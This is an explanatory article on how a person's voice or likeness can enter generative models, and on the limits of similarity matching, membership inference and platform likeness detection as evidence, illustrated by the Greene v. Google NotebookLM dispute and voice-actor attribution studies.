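# Tracing a person's voice or likeness through the training and output of generative models

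## How a person's voice or face enters a generative model, and what can be asked about it

Generative models can produce speech or pictures that people take for someone real. A person's likeness, meaning the features by which others recognise them (here mainly the voice and face), can get into such an output in several ways, and people can seldom tell which from the output alone. To find out, researchers have developed tools that compare recordings, test a model for traces of its training data, or rely on marks or signed records that software can read later. These tools answer different questions, and people in disputes over synthetic voices often confuse them.

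David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, a news programme from the US public broadcaster NPR, for most of a decade. In the fall of 2024 a former colleague emailed to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He spent decades perfecting his voice* (2026) recounts. The voice was that of the male host in NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into a podcast with two synthetic presenters. Greene thought it sounded just like him, down to the "uhhs". Google says the voice is based on a professional actor it hired and paid. Greene sued in January 2026, and the case is going ahead over Google's objection, according to Coats (2026), *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*.

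Greene's lawyers make two claims in their complaint, *Greene v. Google* (2026). They first claim that his voice could not be in the podcasts "without having been in the training data in the first place". They cite a forensic software company that compared his voice with the podcast host's and gave a score of 53 to 60 on a scale from −100 to 100, which the lawyers present as confidence that Google trained on Greene's voice. They also claim that, however the host's voice was made, it sounds enough like Greene's for ordinary listeners to take it for his. This second claim could be true even if the first is false, so a measurement of how alike two voices are does not show whether one was used to make the other.

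### Three routes, and some resemblances that need none

Most voices enter a speech model through pretraining, the long initial phase in which developers train it on as much speech as they can gather. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish text-to-speech system, software that reads text aloud, whose real training speech came from public YouTube videos. After filtering, 1,772 hours remained from 19,969 speaker clusters, or about five minutes per cluster. None of these speakers was included for their particular voice. The other nine tenths of the training data was synthetic speech that the developers generated with a larger model, VoxCPM2. A person whose recordings helped train VoxCPM2 could therefore, in principle, have affected Alania-2 without appearing in its training set. Image generators learn faces similarly from large collections of photographs, but the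 captions often contain names, so a model trained on enough captioned photographs of a celebrity can draw the face from the name alone.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as one person's recordings. Alania-2 offers it to customers as a "professional clone". The customer uploads one to five minutes of speech, and training takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor. This produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that the service loads on top of the shared model.

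The remaining route involves no training on the person. Alania-2's "instant clone" takes a 3-to-30-second reference clip with the request and imitates the voice immediately. This is called zero-shot cloning, and image generators can do the equivalent with a photograph.

Fine-tuned clones tend to be closer to the real voice than instant ones. For the same four speakers, Saygili and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.77 for fine-tuned clones and 0.66 for instant ones, on a scale explained below. But these are averages, and a listener cannot tell from one clip which kind it is. If an adapter is broken, the service falls back on the instant clone of the same voice, so a customer could hear the same named voice twice, generated first from fine-tuned weights and then from a reference clip.

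A generated voice can also resemble a person's when the model was given no data from that person. In 1988 the singer Bette Midler won a case against the Ford Motor Company over a commercial in which another performer mimicked her. A developer who trained a model on a good impressionist would get a synthetic Midler without using any of her recordings, and an actor who happens to talk like a public radio host would give much the same result without intending to imitate anyone. Alania-2's two original voices were created from written descriptions rather than from an actor and belong to no real person, though they presumably sound like someone. NotebookLM's listeners have not agreed on whom they hear: several named Greene, while others named the technology podcaster Leo Laporte or the hosts of the comedy podcast *Armchair Expert*. *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone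 case* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that an anonymous TikTok operator recently argued in their defence that a synthetic narrator sounded like the voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda but was not him.

A cloned voice can accidentally match someone other than the person it was cloned from. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, cloned people who were not on a roster of 1,168 Japanese voice actors and used software to search the roster for the clones. With a general-purpose voice comparison model trained on English, roughly half of the clones matched some actor on the roster. A comparison model trained on Japanese voice actors cut the rate to between 1.5 and 10 percent. These rates measure how often a clone matched anyone on the roster, with over a thousand chances to do so, not the chance that a given clone resembles one given performer.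 Anyone who searches a large catalogue for the source of a synthetic voice should expect to find a match even if the source is not there.

### Four separate questions

A performer in Greene's position usually asks "did they use my voice?" That sentence contains at least four questions, and the answers can differ.

Resemblance concerns only whether the output sounds or looks like the person, while membership concerns whether the training set contained their data. *Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speaker-level membership, whether the developer used any recording of the person, from record-level membership, whether the developer used a specific recording. A broadcaster with thousands of hours on air will mostly care about speaker-level membership, and someone whose private voice message has leaked will care about record-level membership.

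Influence is whether the person's data changed what the model produces. The proper comparison is with a counterfactual model, which the developer would have trained on everything except that person's data. If that model would have produced the same voice, the data had no influence on the voice, even if they were certainly in the training set. Origin, finally, is which system or file an output came from. Nobody disputes the origin in Greene's case, but for an anonymous clip on social media it may be the only question that matters at first.

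Suppose, for illustration, that a developer pretrained a model on thousands of hours of radio, including Greene's programmes, and then fine-tuned it on recordings of a hired actor with a similar delivery. The output resembles Greene, and Greene's recordings are in the training set, but they may have had almost no influence on that particular voice because the actor's recordings shaped it. One side could then correctly say that Greene's recordings were used in training, and the other that they barely affected the voice. Which fact should count is partly a legal matter, and the emphasis may be shifting. Fine, in *Emerging AI governance considerations in creative industries*, sees the analysis moving from whether a company processed personal data lawfully to whether anyone authorised the synthetic likeness.

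The methods divide up roughly as follows.

| Method | Question it answers | Who must cooperate | Action needed before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity matching | Resemblance | Nobody, given a sample of the output and recordings or photographs of the person | No |
| Membership inference (a statistical test for given data in a training set) | Membership | Nobody, if the model is open to queries; the developer, for tests that need its weights | No |
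| Training data attribution (an estimate of how much given data changed a model or an output) | Influence | The developer, who usually holds both weights and training data | No, but the data must still exist |
| Watermark in outputs (a hidden signal that a matching detector can find) | Origin | The operator of the generator, and whoever holds the detector | No, but the mark must be there when the output leaves the system |
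| Radioactive watermark (a mark in recordings that survives into the outputs of a model trained on them) | Membership | Whoever publishes the recordings; the model must be open to queries | Yes |
| Content credentials (signed records of a file's origin and edits) | Origin | Makers of recording, generating and editing tools, and the platforms that pass files on | No, but signing starts when the file does |

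### Measuring resemblance

Software compares voices using an identity embedding, a list of numbers computed from a recording or photograph so that items from the same person lie close together. For voices, this is usually called a speaker embedding. A neural network trained on recordings of many speakers learns to compute it and to disregard what they are saying. *Audio Avatar Fingerprinting* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to average the embeddings of a few verified recordings of the person and compare the result with the embedding of the clip in question.

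The comparison is normally by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers and ignores their length:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the embeddings are a = (2, 1, 2) for a performer's average, b = (1, 2, 2) for a synthetic clip, and c = (1, 2, −2) for a stranger's recording. Then ‖a‖, ‖b‖ and ‖c‖ all equal 3. The products for the performer and the clip sum to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. For the performer and the stranger, the products sum to 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so their similarity is 0. Similarity can range from −1 to 1.

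That range looks a lot like the scale in Greene's complaint divided by 100, and the complaint mentions cosine similarity when it describes the forensic company's work. If the score is a cosine of 0.53 to 0.60, it is not a probability, so it doesn't mean there is a 53 percent chance that Google trained on Greene. The company also compared the synthetic host with other NPR presenters and found little or no similarity. This is a sensible check because it makes it less likely that the score merely reflects a house style. It strengthens the case that the host sounds like Greene, but it isn't evidence that Google trained on his voice.

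Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a score into a verdict. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that the test flags, and the true positive rate is the share of cases with the property that it flags. Saygili and colleagues report both rates for the check that their service runs before it fine-tunes a voice, when the voice's owner has to read a random sentence aloud. They compared real recordings of 13 people. At a threshold of 0.45, the check accepted 0.45 percent of 2,460 pairs from different speakers (the false positive rate) and rejected 0.5 percent of 84 pairs from the same speaker, for a true positive rate of 99.5 percent. One error in 84 would be 1.2 percent, so the 0.5 percent figure must be some kind of interpolation, and 13 people is a small sample. A threshold chosen for one embedding network also does not carry over to another, because each network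 has its own spread of scores.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Researchers often summarise a test's performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that the test scores a random true case above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A test with a high AUC can still miss most true cases at a threshold that gives few false alarms. In one of the main experiments of Cai and colleagues, the record-level test reached an AUC of 0.896, but it caught just 28 percent of the recordings in the training set at a threshold that flagged only 1 percent of non-members. The 28 percent figure is the relevant one for an accusation against a named company. At that threshold, the test would still wrongly flag 1,000 of every 100,000 clips that were not in the training set.

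The results a test can achieve also depend on the auditor's access to the model. With black-box access, an auditor can only query the model and see its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the weights and the gradients, which show how each weight would have to change for the model to fit a given recording better. Products often allow less access than either term suggests. The membership test of Cai and colleagues counts as black-box, but it requires the auditor to supply reference clips, which a product with a fixed set of voices may not accept. In a service built like Alania-2, an auditor who queries the shared model will not detect a clone whose traces are in a separate adapter. White-box access does not include the list of training files, which would settle the membership question without statistics if the developer provided it completely and honestly.

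### Why tests of the training set miss zero-shot cloning

Cai and colleagues write the operation of a modern text-to-speech model as

speech = F(text, reference; θ)

where θ stands for the weights. Training sets θ, and after that it stays fixed. The reference clip is an input on the same footing as the text, and when the request is over the model is exactly what it was before. Now compare two worlds, one in which somebody cloned Greene from a ten-second clip and one in which nobody did. θ is identical in both. Any test that examines θ, whether directly or through queries, must therefore give the same result in both, and white-box access does not help.

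A model can imitate the voice of someone who was not in its training data because of how it was trained. Voicebox, a speech model from 2023, learns by filling gaps. Its developers hide a stretch of a recording, and the model has to reconstruct it from the transcript and the audio on either side. To do this well, it has to pick up the speaker's voice from the surrounding audio. After training on enough speakers, it can do this for new voices too. When someone uses the model, a reference clip takes the place of the surrounding audio.

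Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, tested how much the person's own training data add to this ability. They trained Voicebox on 50,000 hours of English speech, then trained it again from scratch without ten of the speakers. Given reference clips of those ten, the original model produced speech with an average similarity of 0.708 to the clips, and the retrained model's speech scored 0.687. Real recordings of two different people score around 0.17 on this measure, so the retrained model kept nearly all of the ability. Some of the small loss may be ordinary variation between training runs, because the retrained model also did slightly worse (0.643 against 0.649) on speakers who were in neither training set. In a separate test, the original model's imitation of a speaker from another corpus, who was not in its training data, scored 0.678.

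A membership test on a zero-shot clone of someone outside the training set would correctly return "not a member", but this wouldn't show that nobody had copied the voice. Any evidence of copying would be in the operator's request logs, in saved clips, or in a mark or signed record on the output. Saved clips are worth checking even when a product offers only a fixed menu of voices. Alania-2, for example, keeps a reference clip and an average speaker embedding for each of its two original voices. If an operator later trains a new model on clips that customers have sent in, whether the voice is in the training set becomes an open question again for that model.

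Deleting a person's recordings and retraining does almost nothing to block their voice, as the similarity of 0.687 shows, because the model can clone voices it wasn't trained on. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) instead suppresses the internal activity that carries the unwanted voice while the model is running. Kim and colleagues change the weights by training the model to answer that person's clips with a random voice, which brought similarity for the ten speakers down to 0.169. This also worked on the outsider (0.186), but it required training on the outsider's recordings, which the original model had not needed to clone their voice.

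## Matching an output to a person by similarity

People usually try similarity matching first because it requires no help from the company that built the model. For each person who wants protection, an investigator computes an average embedding from verified recordings or photographs. Engineers call this step enrolment, and the enrolled people make up the roster. The investigator then compares the suspect clip or picture with each person's average and flags a match wherever the cosine similarity reaches a threshold.

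To set the threshold, the investigator scores many pairs of recordings from different people and picks a value that only a small share of the pairs, say 0.1 percent, exceed. The threshold holds only for material prepared in the same way. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) measured this for faces, using thresholds that should have accepted 1 percent of strangers. On tightly cropped and aligned photographs, the networks accepted between 0.79 and 2.04 percent. On whole photographs, they accepted between 2.32 and 5.36 percent, because shared backgrounds and framing also raise the score. For one network, the correct threshold rose from 0.288 to 0.402.

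### One named person or a whole roster

Checking a clip against one named person takes a single comparison, but searching a roster takes one for every person on it, and each comparison could produce a false match. If the false positive rate is 0.1 percent per comparison, the comparisons are independent, and the roster has 1,168 people, as Kato's did, a voice belonging to nobody on the roster will still match somebody about 69 percent of the time (1 − 0.999^1168). Reducing that to 1 percent would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 116,000 per comparison, which takes a very large set of test recordings to verify.

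A clone that matches one actor is likely to match others with the same type of voice, so the comparisons are not independent. When Kato used a network trained on English to compare clones of people outside the roster with the actors on it, each clone matched 4.7 to 5.7 actors on average. If those matches had been independent, more than 99 percent of the clones would have matched at least one actor. Only about half did, and those matched roughly ten actors each. The risk to an innocent person therefore depends heavily on how common their type of voice is on the roster.

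Naming one suspect in advance avoids the problem only if something other than the resemblance suggested the name. Kato also rescored the clones as one-to-one checks. A random innocent actor matched 2.8 percent of the time with a network trained on Japanese voice actors and 10.1 percent with the English one. The actor whom the clone most resembled matched between 8 and 43 percent of the time. Greene's case is closer to the second, since his name came up because of the resemblance. Comparing his score with the best match among, say, a thousand unrelated male broadcasters would be fairer than comparing it with the scores of a few NPR colleagues.

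### Kato's test on Japanese voice actors

Kato gathered the actors' demo recordings, mostly from talent agencies' websites, and cut about 63 hours of audio into 56,568 segments of three to four seconds. In the first experiment, which used no clones, software found the most similar other segment for each one, and Kato counted how often the match belonged to a different actor. The English network got 13.3 percent wrong, and an ensemble of four networks got 4.6 percent wrong. Kato then re-ranked the candidates with statistical models that compare embeddings and learn to distinguish differences between people from differences between recordings of one person. The ensemble's error fell to about 2.6 percent, partly because this test used a smaller roster of 497 actors.

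Even the 2.6 percent error rate is optimistic, because a correct match could pair two segments of the same demo reel, with the same microphone and the same performance. When Kato required the matching segment to come from a different recording, the error after re-ranking was 13.0 percent. This figure is more relevant to disputes over synthetic voices, which always involve different recordings. Kato attributes the remaining error to the geometry of the embeddings, since neither recalibration nor more elaborate scoring removed it. That conclusion applies only to the networks in the study, because Kato did not try retraining them and the choice of network made a large difference throughout.

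Voice actors are hard to match because a demo reel may include narration, dialogue and several characters, so one actor's recordings vary and overlap with other people's. With the same re-ranking, the software made no errors on a control group of professional speakers reading in a neutral voice. Kato cites a study by Yamamoto and colleagues of ten actresses who each performed five character styles. At the threshold where false matches and misses were equally common, the English network erred on 2.6 percent of comparisons within a style and 25.1 percent of comparisons across styles.

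Kato then cloned actors on the roster and checked whether the software could trace the clones back to them. One of the cloning tools was Seed-VC, which converts a recording of one speaker into the voice of another. The table gives the results for Seed-VC with 120 actors at four thresholds. A miss is a clone whose similarity to its own actor fell below the threshold. A wrongful accusation is a clone whose best match was a different actor, with a similarity above the threshold.

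| Threshold | English network: missed | English network: wrongful accusation | Japanese voice-actor network: missed | Japanese voice-actor network: wrongful accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of real recordings match a wrong actor | 85.8% | 0.3% | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| 5% | 73.2% | 2.1% | 30.3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 65.0% | 5.4% | 23.9% | 0.4% |
| False matches and misses equally common on real recordings | 31.8% | 19.0% | 18.2% | 1.5% |

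The table shows the usual trade-off between missing clones and making wrongful accusations. If many clones of the right person score lower than the most similar innocent person, an operator who sets the threshold low enough to catch those clones will also accuse the innocent person. With the English network, an operator who wanted almost no wrongful accusations would miss six clones in seven.

The clones carry the actor's identity, since a clone's nearest neighbour among all the clones was another clone of the same actor at least 95 percent of the time. But synthetic speech is slightly separated from real speech in the embedding space, so a threshold set on real recordings is wrong for synthetic speech, and a score below it is weak evidence that a clip is not a clone. Kato examined audio compression, the spoken text and the vocoder (the component that turns a model's output into sound) as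 possible causes, but none of them explained most of the gap.

### What a better-matched network fixes

The Japanese network had lower rates of both errors at every threshold in the table. Across all the cloning tools, it matched clones of actors on the roster to the wrong actor in 1.5 to 10 percent of cases, against 12 to 19 percent for the English network. For clones of 65 freelance actors outside the roster, it matched the clone to the wrong actor in 14 to 18 percent of cases, against 46 to 54 percent for the English network.

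The choice of network also affected whose segments were misidentified. Without any cloning, the English network misidentified 24.5 percent of women's segments and 6.3 percent of men's. With the Japanese network, the rates were 2.1 and 2.9 percent. Kato had gender labels for only 458 of the actors, and the size of the gap depends on how many women and men are on the roster, so the exact difference would not apply to another roster. Still, reporting only the overall error would have hidden that the English network misidentified women's segments almost four times as often as men's.

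The developer of the better network reportedly trained it on clips from commercial visual novels (story-driven video games) without the voice actors' consent. Kato used it to show that a matched network helps, but advises operators to train their own on recordings from actors who have agreed. No ready-made network of that kind was available.

Requiring two networks to agree can also help prevent false matches. Kato generated 60 voices from written descriptions, with no reference recording. The Japanese network matched 11.7 percent of them to an actor on the roster and the English network matched 16.7 percent, but no voice was matched by both. Sixty voices from one generator is a small sample, but requiring agreement looks like an easy safeguard. Testing more clips of the same synthetic voice helps less, because the errors repeat. When several clones of one actor were matched to wrong people,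 39 to 65 percent of them were matched to the same wrong person.

Kato mainly recommends letting the system abstain. When the English network abstained on the half of the segments where the best two candidates were closest, its error on the rest fell from 13.3 to 4.4 percent. The full system would first run a detector for synthetic speech, then a network suited to the voices, with a separate threshold for each person, and send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Separate thresholds matter because the best value for the English network ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 between actors. Kato did not test the full system, and proposes it for finding clips to examine further, not for ordering takedowns.

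### Human listeners

Human review is limited by how poorly people judge acted voices. Kato describes an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues with 798 regular viewers of a VTuber, an online performer who appears as an animated character. The viewers heard pairs of acted clips and judged whether the same person had spoken both. When they knew neither voice, they did worse than guessing, answering "same" more often when the speakers were different than when they were the same.

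The viewers did a little better when one of the voices belonged to the performer they followed. They accepted about 73 percent of same-speaker pairs, going by the published sensitivity scores, but also 56 percent of different-speaker pairs, which Kato's software separated easily. The experiment used a single performer, one trial per condition and a fixed order, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But it suggests that fans think they hear a familiar voice more often than it is present.

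Claims like Greene's second one, that ordinary listeners would take the podcast host for him, are about what listeners believe, so listeners' testimony is relevant even if they are wrong about the source. That testimony is poor evidence of whose recordings a developer used. It also depends on who is asked, since regular listeners to *Morning Edition* may well answer differently from people who have never heard Greene.

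### Faces

With ordinary photographs, face matching works much better than Kato's voice matching. *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (Cooper and Farid, 2026) compared pairs of good frontal photographs using ArcFace, a widely used face embedding network. Two photographs of the same person had an average similarity of 0.71, while photographs of two people of the same gender and race averaged 0.04. At a threshold meant to wrongly match one pair of strangers in a million, the software would miss about 0.005 percent of true pairs. Both rates are extrapolated from a fitted curve, since the 400 faces of strangers give fewer than 80,000 pairs.

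Matching becomes unreliable when a generator has drawn part of the face. After a masked US immigration agent shot and killed a civilian in Minnesota, people online used the chatbot Grok to "remove" the mask, then used the resulting picture to accuse a newspaper publisher who was not involved. Cooper and Farid tested this kind of reconstruction on photographs of 91 US senators in masks, with ChatGPT and Gemini drawing the hidden part. At a threshold that accepted 1 percent of strangers, the face-recognition model ArcFace failed to match 8.1 percent of the reconstructed faces to the senator's official portrait. At a threshold that accepted one stranger in a million, it failed on 52.3 percent. The similarity scores for a hundred ChatGPT reconstructions of one senator ranged from 0.29 to 0.54.

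These failures differ from Kato's missed clones. The image models' input did not show the mouth and chin, so the models generated them without that information, and a low score correctly reflects this. A deepfake made from clear photographs of the whole face should be easier to match, but the trade-off between false matches and misses is the same.

False matches between generated faces are also common. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested pairs of "twins", faces generated from the same written description with different random starting points. Face matching software judged them to be the same person in 47 to 66 percent of passport-style comparisons. Generators also produce less varied faces for some groups than for others. The researchers had to discard 70 percent of one generator's West African faces as near-duplicates, compared with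 26 percent of its Northern European ones. Groups with more uniform faces tended to have more false matches. As with Kato's gender gap, a single threshold can expose one group to more false accusations than another.

### Likeness detection on platforms

Video platforms now offer face matching as a service. Meta began testing it in 2024 against scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that YouTube started offering likeness detection to creators in its Partner Program in October 2025 and opened it to all adult creators in May 2026. *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (YouTube, 2026) explains that celebrities can use it without a channel.

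To enrol, a person submits a government ID and a short selfie video. YouTube builds a face template from the selfie and the person's own uploads, and scans each newly uploaded video once for a match. It does not scan older videos. Possible matches go into a queue, where the person can ask for removal, file a copyright claim if the video reuses their footage, or leave the video up. Removal requests go to YouTube's staff, who may refuse them, for example because the video is a parody.

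This design avoids some of the problems in Kato's study. The roster contains only people who have asked to be on it, and a person looks at each match before anything happens to the video. But the roster can be huge. If 100,000 people enrol and the software makes one false match per million comparisons, a stranger's face in a new video would match somebody on the roster about one time in ten.

The error rate of YouTube's tool is not public. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* noted that the company had not shared accuracy or false positive figures when it opened the tool to celebrities. YouTube warns users that the tool may flag genuine footage of them and may miss altered videos. In Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026), the company said that creators had asked it to remove relatively few of the videos they were shown,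 because most were harmless. The low number of requests could mean that the tool is very accurate and its users don't mind being imitated, or that it mostly finds users' own clips.

Matching errors can have more serious consequences since August 2026, when YouTube introduced likeness claims, which can block a video completely. Rijo reports that uploaders can dispute a claim on four grounds: the video is not altered or AI-generated, the claimed content does not appear in it, the person consented, or the video is parody, satire or in the public interest. The first two correspond to software errors. None of the four concerns training. A video can infringe the policy even if its maker used a model that was not trained on the person's voice or likeness, and adding an AI label does not excuse it.

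YouTube plans to add voice matching to its likeness detection as an extra layer to make matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). Stout reported in October, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, that it would arrive later in the year. On 4 December, YouTube began rolling out a separate tool that looks for AI imitations of participating artists' singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). The artist again decides whether to request removal.

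An artist can easily say whether she recorded a song, but it is much harder for her to tell whether a synthetic singer imitates her or just has a similar voice. Kato's results suggest that the software cannot reliably distinguish the two either. If singers' voices are as similar to one another as voice actors' are, the review step will let through some claims against synthetic voices that are not copies.

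### Resemblance without training

Researchers use generators to make collections of artificial faces so that developers can train face recognition without photographs of real people. A generator that reproduces people from its own training set defeats this purpose, so these researchers have already had to work out what a match shows about training. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) compared artificial faces with the photographs used to train their generators. At a similarity threshold meant to match only 0.01 percent of pairs of different people, almost every artificial face matched a training photograph. The paper treated this as leakage of real identities.

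*Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with photographs that the generators had never seen. At a threshold that allows 0.1 percent false matches, practically every artificial face in all nine collections studied matched someone in CASIA-WebFace, a set of 494,000 photographs of real people. Several of the generators had not used that set. The matches occurred because comparing one face with 494,000 photographs at that rate is expected to produce 494 false matches.

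Similarity matching can also miss photographs that a generator learned from. The generator behind HyperFace, a collection of generated faces, learned from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. One recognition network matched 0.3 percent of HyperFace's faces to CelebA, while another matched 97.4 percent. An investigator's conclusion about whether the generator had learned from CelebA could therefore have depended on which network they chose.

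Borsukiewicz and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for ordinary resemblance. Their score is the percentage chance that a random artificial face is closer to its most similar real photograph than a random real face is to the most similar real photograph of someone else. A score of 50 means that the artificial faces are no closer to real people than real people are to each other, and a higher score suggests copying. Three of the nine collections, CemiFace, SFace2 and IDNet, showed signs of copying. The method requires the suspected training photographs and many outputs, and it scores a whole collection, so it would not settle a dispute about one person.

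*FaceKit* (2026) used a similar baseline for a model that generates images of patients with rare diseases. The researchers set the threshold so that 1 percent of real images held back from training matched a training image, and only 0.17 percent of the generated images did. This is reassuring, but the test would understate copying if generated faces sit apart from real ones in the embedding space, as Kato's cloned voices did.

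Similarity scores can thus contribute to evidence about training when there is a suitable baseline, and some membership tests and estimates of influence use them this way. A match without a baseline is not evidence about training. The strongest illustration in Kato's study comes from real recordings of the freelance actors, which no generative model produced. The English network matched these recordings to someone on the roster 48.9 percent of the time, about as often as it matched the actors' clones.

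## Membership tests on models fine-tuned on a person's data

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular recording or photograph was in its training set, whereas similarity matching compares an output with a person. The auditor measures how closely the model can reproduce the item. If the model does clearly better than on comparable material it never trained on, the item was probably in the set. These tests work best on fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning repeats a small amount of data many times.

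### Why training data leave a trace

Training adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce its average error on the training set. For recordings x₁ to x_N, the training software looks for weights that make this quantity small:

(1/N) · [ℓ(x₁; θ) + … + ℓ(x_N; θ)]

The loss, ℓ, measures how badly the model reproduces a recording. Much of what the model learns in training, such as how English vowels sound, helps it reproduce any speech. But it can also learn details specific to particular recordings, such as a pause before one word or a rise in pitch at the end of a sentence. These details don't recur in other recordings, so the loss is usually a little lower on training data than on new data. The gap widens as the model trains repeatedly on the same few hours of speech.

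A membership test turns this gap into a score. An auditor with white-box access can use the loss directly. One who can only query the model can instead have it try to reproduce the recording, then measure how close the output is to the original.

Some recordings are easier to reproduce than others. A slow, clear reading from outside the training set might score higher than a mumbled voice message from inside it, so the auditor needs to know what scores to expect from similar recordings that were in the training set (members) and that were not (non-members). If the model from before fine-tuning is available, the auditor can check how much the error on the recording has fallen since. Otherwise, the auditor can train a shadow model, a similar model whose training data they choose. Because they know which recordings went into it, they can train a classifier to tell its members from its non-members,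 then apply the classifier to the model under test. This technique, which Shokri and colleagues introduced in 2017, relies on the two models behaving alike.

### Early tests on speech systems

Most early membership tests checked whether a single item was in a model's training data. *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models* (Song and Shmatikov, 2018) instead tested whether a text model had trained on a given user's writing. The test scored above 0.95 on nearly every measure, even when the shadow models' training settings differed from the target's. With 4,000 users, though, its precision (the share of positive results that are correct) fell below 0.8.

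*The Audio Auditor* (Miao, Xue and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to speech recognition software, which should transcribe people better if it was trained on their speech. The auditor submits several recordings of a person and sees only the transcripts. For each recording, the test records how similar the transcript is to the true text, which characters are missing or extra, how long the recording is and how fast the person speaks. A classifier trained on shadow models then uses a summary of these measurements across the person's recordings to predict whether the person was in the training set.

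The test was right 78.8 percent of the time, or 75.4 percent with only nine recordings per person. In a trial on Apple's Siri, it was right more than 80 percent of the time. The precision and recall that Miao and colleagues report imply that the 78.8 percent version wrongly flagged about a quarter of the people who were not in the training set, an error rate far too high to base an accusation on.

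Later researchers tested speaker recognition systems, which identify people by their voices, notably with SLMIA-SR, a 2023 method. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition Models* (2026) proposes a similar test for face recognition, based on how a person's photographs cluster in the embedding space. None of these systems generates speech or pictures. Cai and colleagues describe their September 2026 test as the first black-box membership test for modern text-to-speech models.

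### Having a model recite a known recording

In this test, the auditor gives the model a recording of the person as the reference clip and the recording's transcript as the text to speak. The model then produces its own version of the same sentence in the same voice. Cai and colleagues call this recitation.

Zero-shot cloning copies the voice in a supplied recording whether or not the model trained on it, but a model that did train on it also tends to reproduce its finer details, such as the pitch contour and the position of pauses. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues kept the text fixed and supplied either half of the recording or all of it. The full recording brought the output closer to the original for both members and non-members, but the gap between their average similarities grew from 0.010 to 0.019. This gap is still tiny, and most of the method is designed to make it measurable.

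They also tried four other queries: giving the model the first half and having it continue, using only an excerpt, adding noise to the clip, and replacing words in the transcript with similar-sounding ones. Recitation worked best for both forms of the membership question. The altered transcript did almost as well on the speaker-level question, because the words hardly matter when the auditor only wants to identify the voice.

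The speaker-level test uses several recordings of the person, normally three, which need not be from the training set. The model recites each one five times. The auditor joins the outputs into one long recording and the originals into another, then computes a speaker embedding for each. The score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Joining the audio first works better than averaging the embeddings of short clips, which are unreliable. Joining raised the AUC from 0.772 to 0.841 for XTTS-v2, the hardest model to test.

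The auditor calculates similarity much as in the previous section but has to interpret the score differently. A high score is normal here because the model has just been given a recording of the person. The auditor therefore has to test whether the score is higher than for similar people who were not in the training set, which requires a matched comparison group.

**The record-level test** requires the exact recording in question. Speaker embeddings are poorly suited to it because embedding networks learn to discard the details that distinguish one recording of a person from another. Cai and colleagues instead use WavLM, a general speech network, and keep the output of all 24 layers for each short slice of audio.

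The generated version never has quite the same timing as the original, so the software uses dynamic time warping to stretch and compress it until the same sounds line up. Without this step, the test did little better than guessing. The software then computes the similarity for each slice at each layer, and a small neural network turns the sequence into a score. The network can give more weight to a long run of close matches than to a few scattered ones.

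The auditor trains this network on a shadow model, which they make by fine-tuning the developer's public base model on other people's recordings. They therefore have to know which base model the developer used. The auditor runs the model ten times on each recording, and the test uses both the average and the variation of the results, because outputs for members tend to vary less between runs.

### What the tests found

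Cai and colleagues fine-tuned three public text-to-speech models, CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2, on two collections of read English speech. VCTK has speakers with a range of accents, and British Dialect covers six regional varieties from Britain and Ireland. They drew 50 speakers from each collection for the target model and another 50 for the shadow model. In each group, they used recordings from some speakers for fine-tuning and excluded the other speakers. The target models trained on 5,000 recordings from VCTK or 3,000 from British Dialect.

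The speaker-level AUC ranged from 0.841, for XTTS-v2 on VCTK, to nearly 1.0, for CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS on British Dialect. The record-level AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. For CosyVoice2 on VCTK, at a threshold that flagged 1 percent of non-members, the speaker-level test found 85.3 percent of members and the record-level test found 28.1 percent. The record-level test found about the same share when every comparison recording came from a speaker in the training set, so it detects particular recordings and not just their speakers' voices.

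The 1 percent false positive rate in the speaker-level test deserves some caution. Fewer than 50 people were left out of fine-tuning, so one wrongly flagged person would be more than 2 percent of them. The 1 percent figure presumably comes from testing many sets of recordings from the same few people, so it is weak evidence of how the rate would vary among new people. The conditions were also favourable, because members and non-members came from the same collection. An auditor of a commercial product would have to find comparable speakers and set the threshold without knowing whose recordings were used in fine-tuning.

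Even if the error rates are exactly right, they don't give the chance that a positive result is correct. That also depends on how common real uses are among the cases tested. Suppose that auditors test 10,000 suspected uses and 1 in 100 is real:

| | Speaker-level test | Record-level test |
|---|---|---|
| Real uses found, out of 100 | 85 | 28 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 | 99 | 99 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 46% | 22% |

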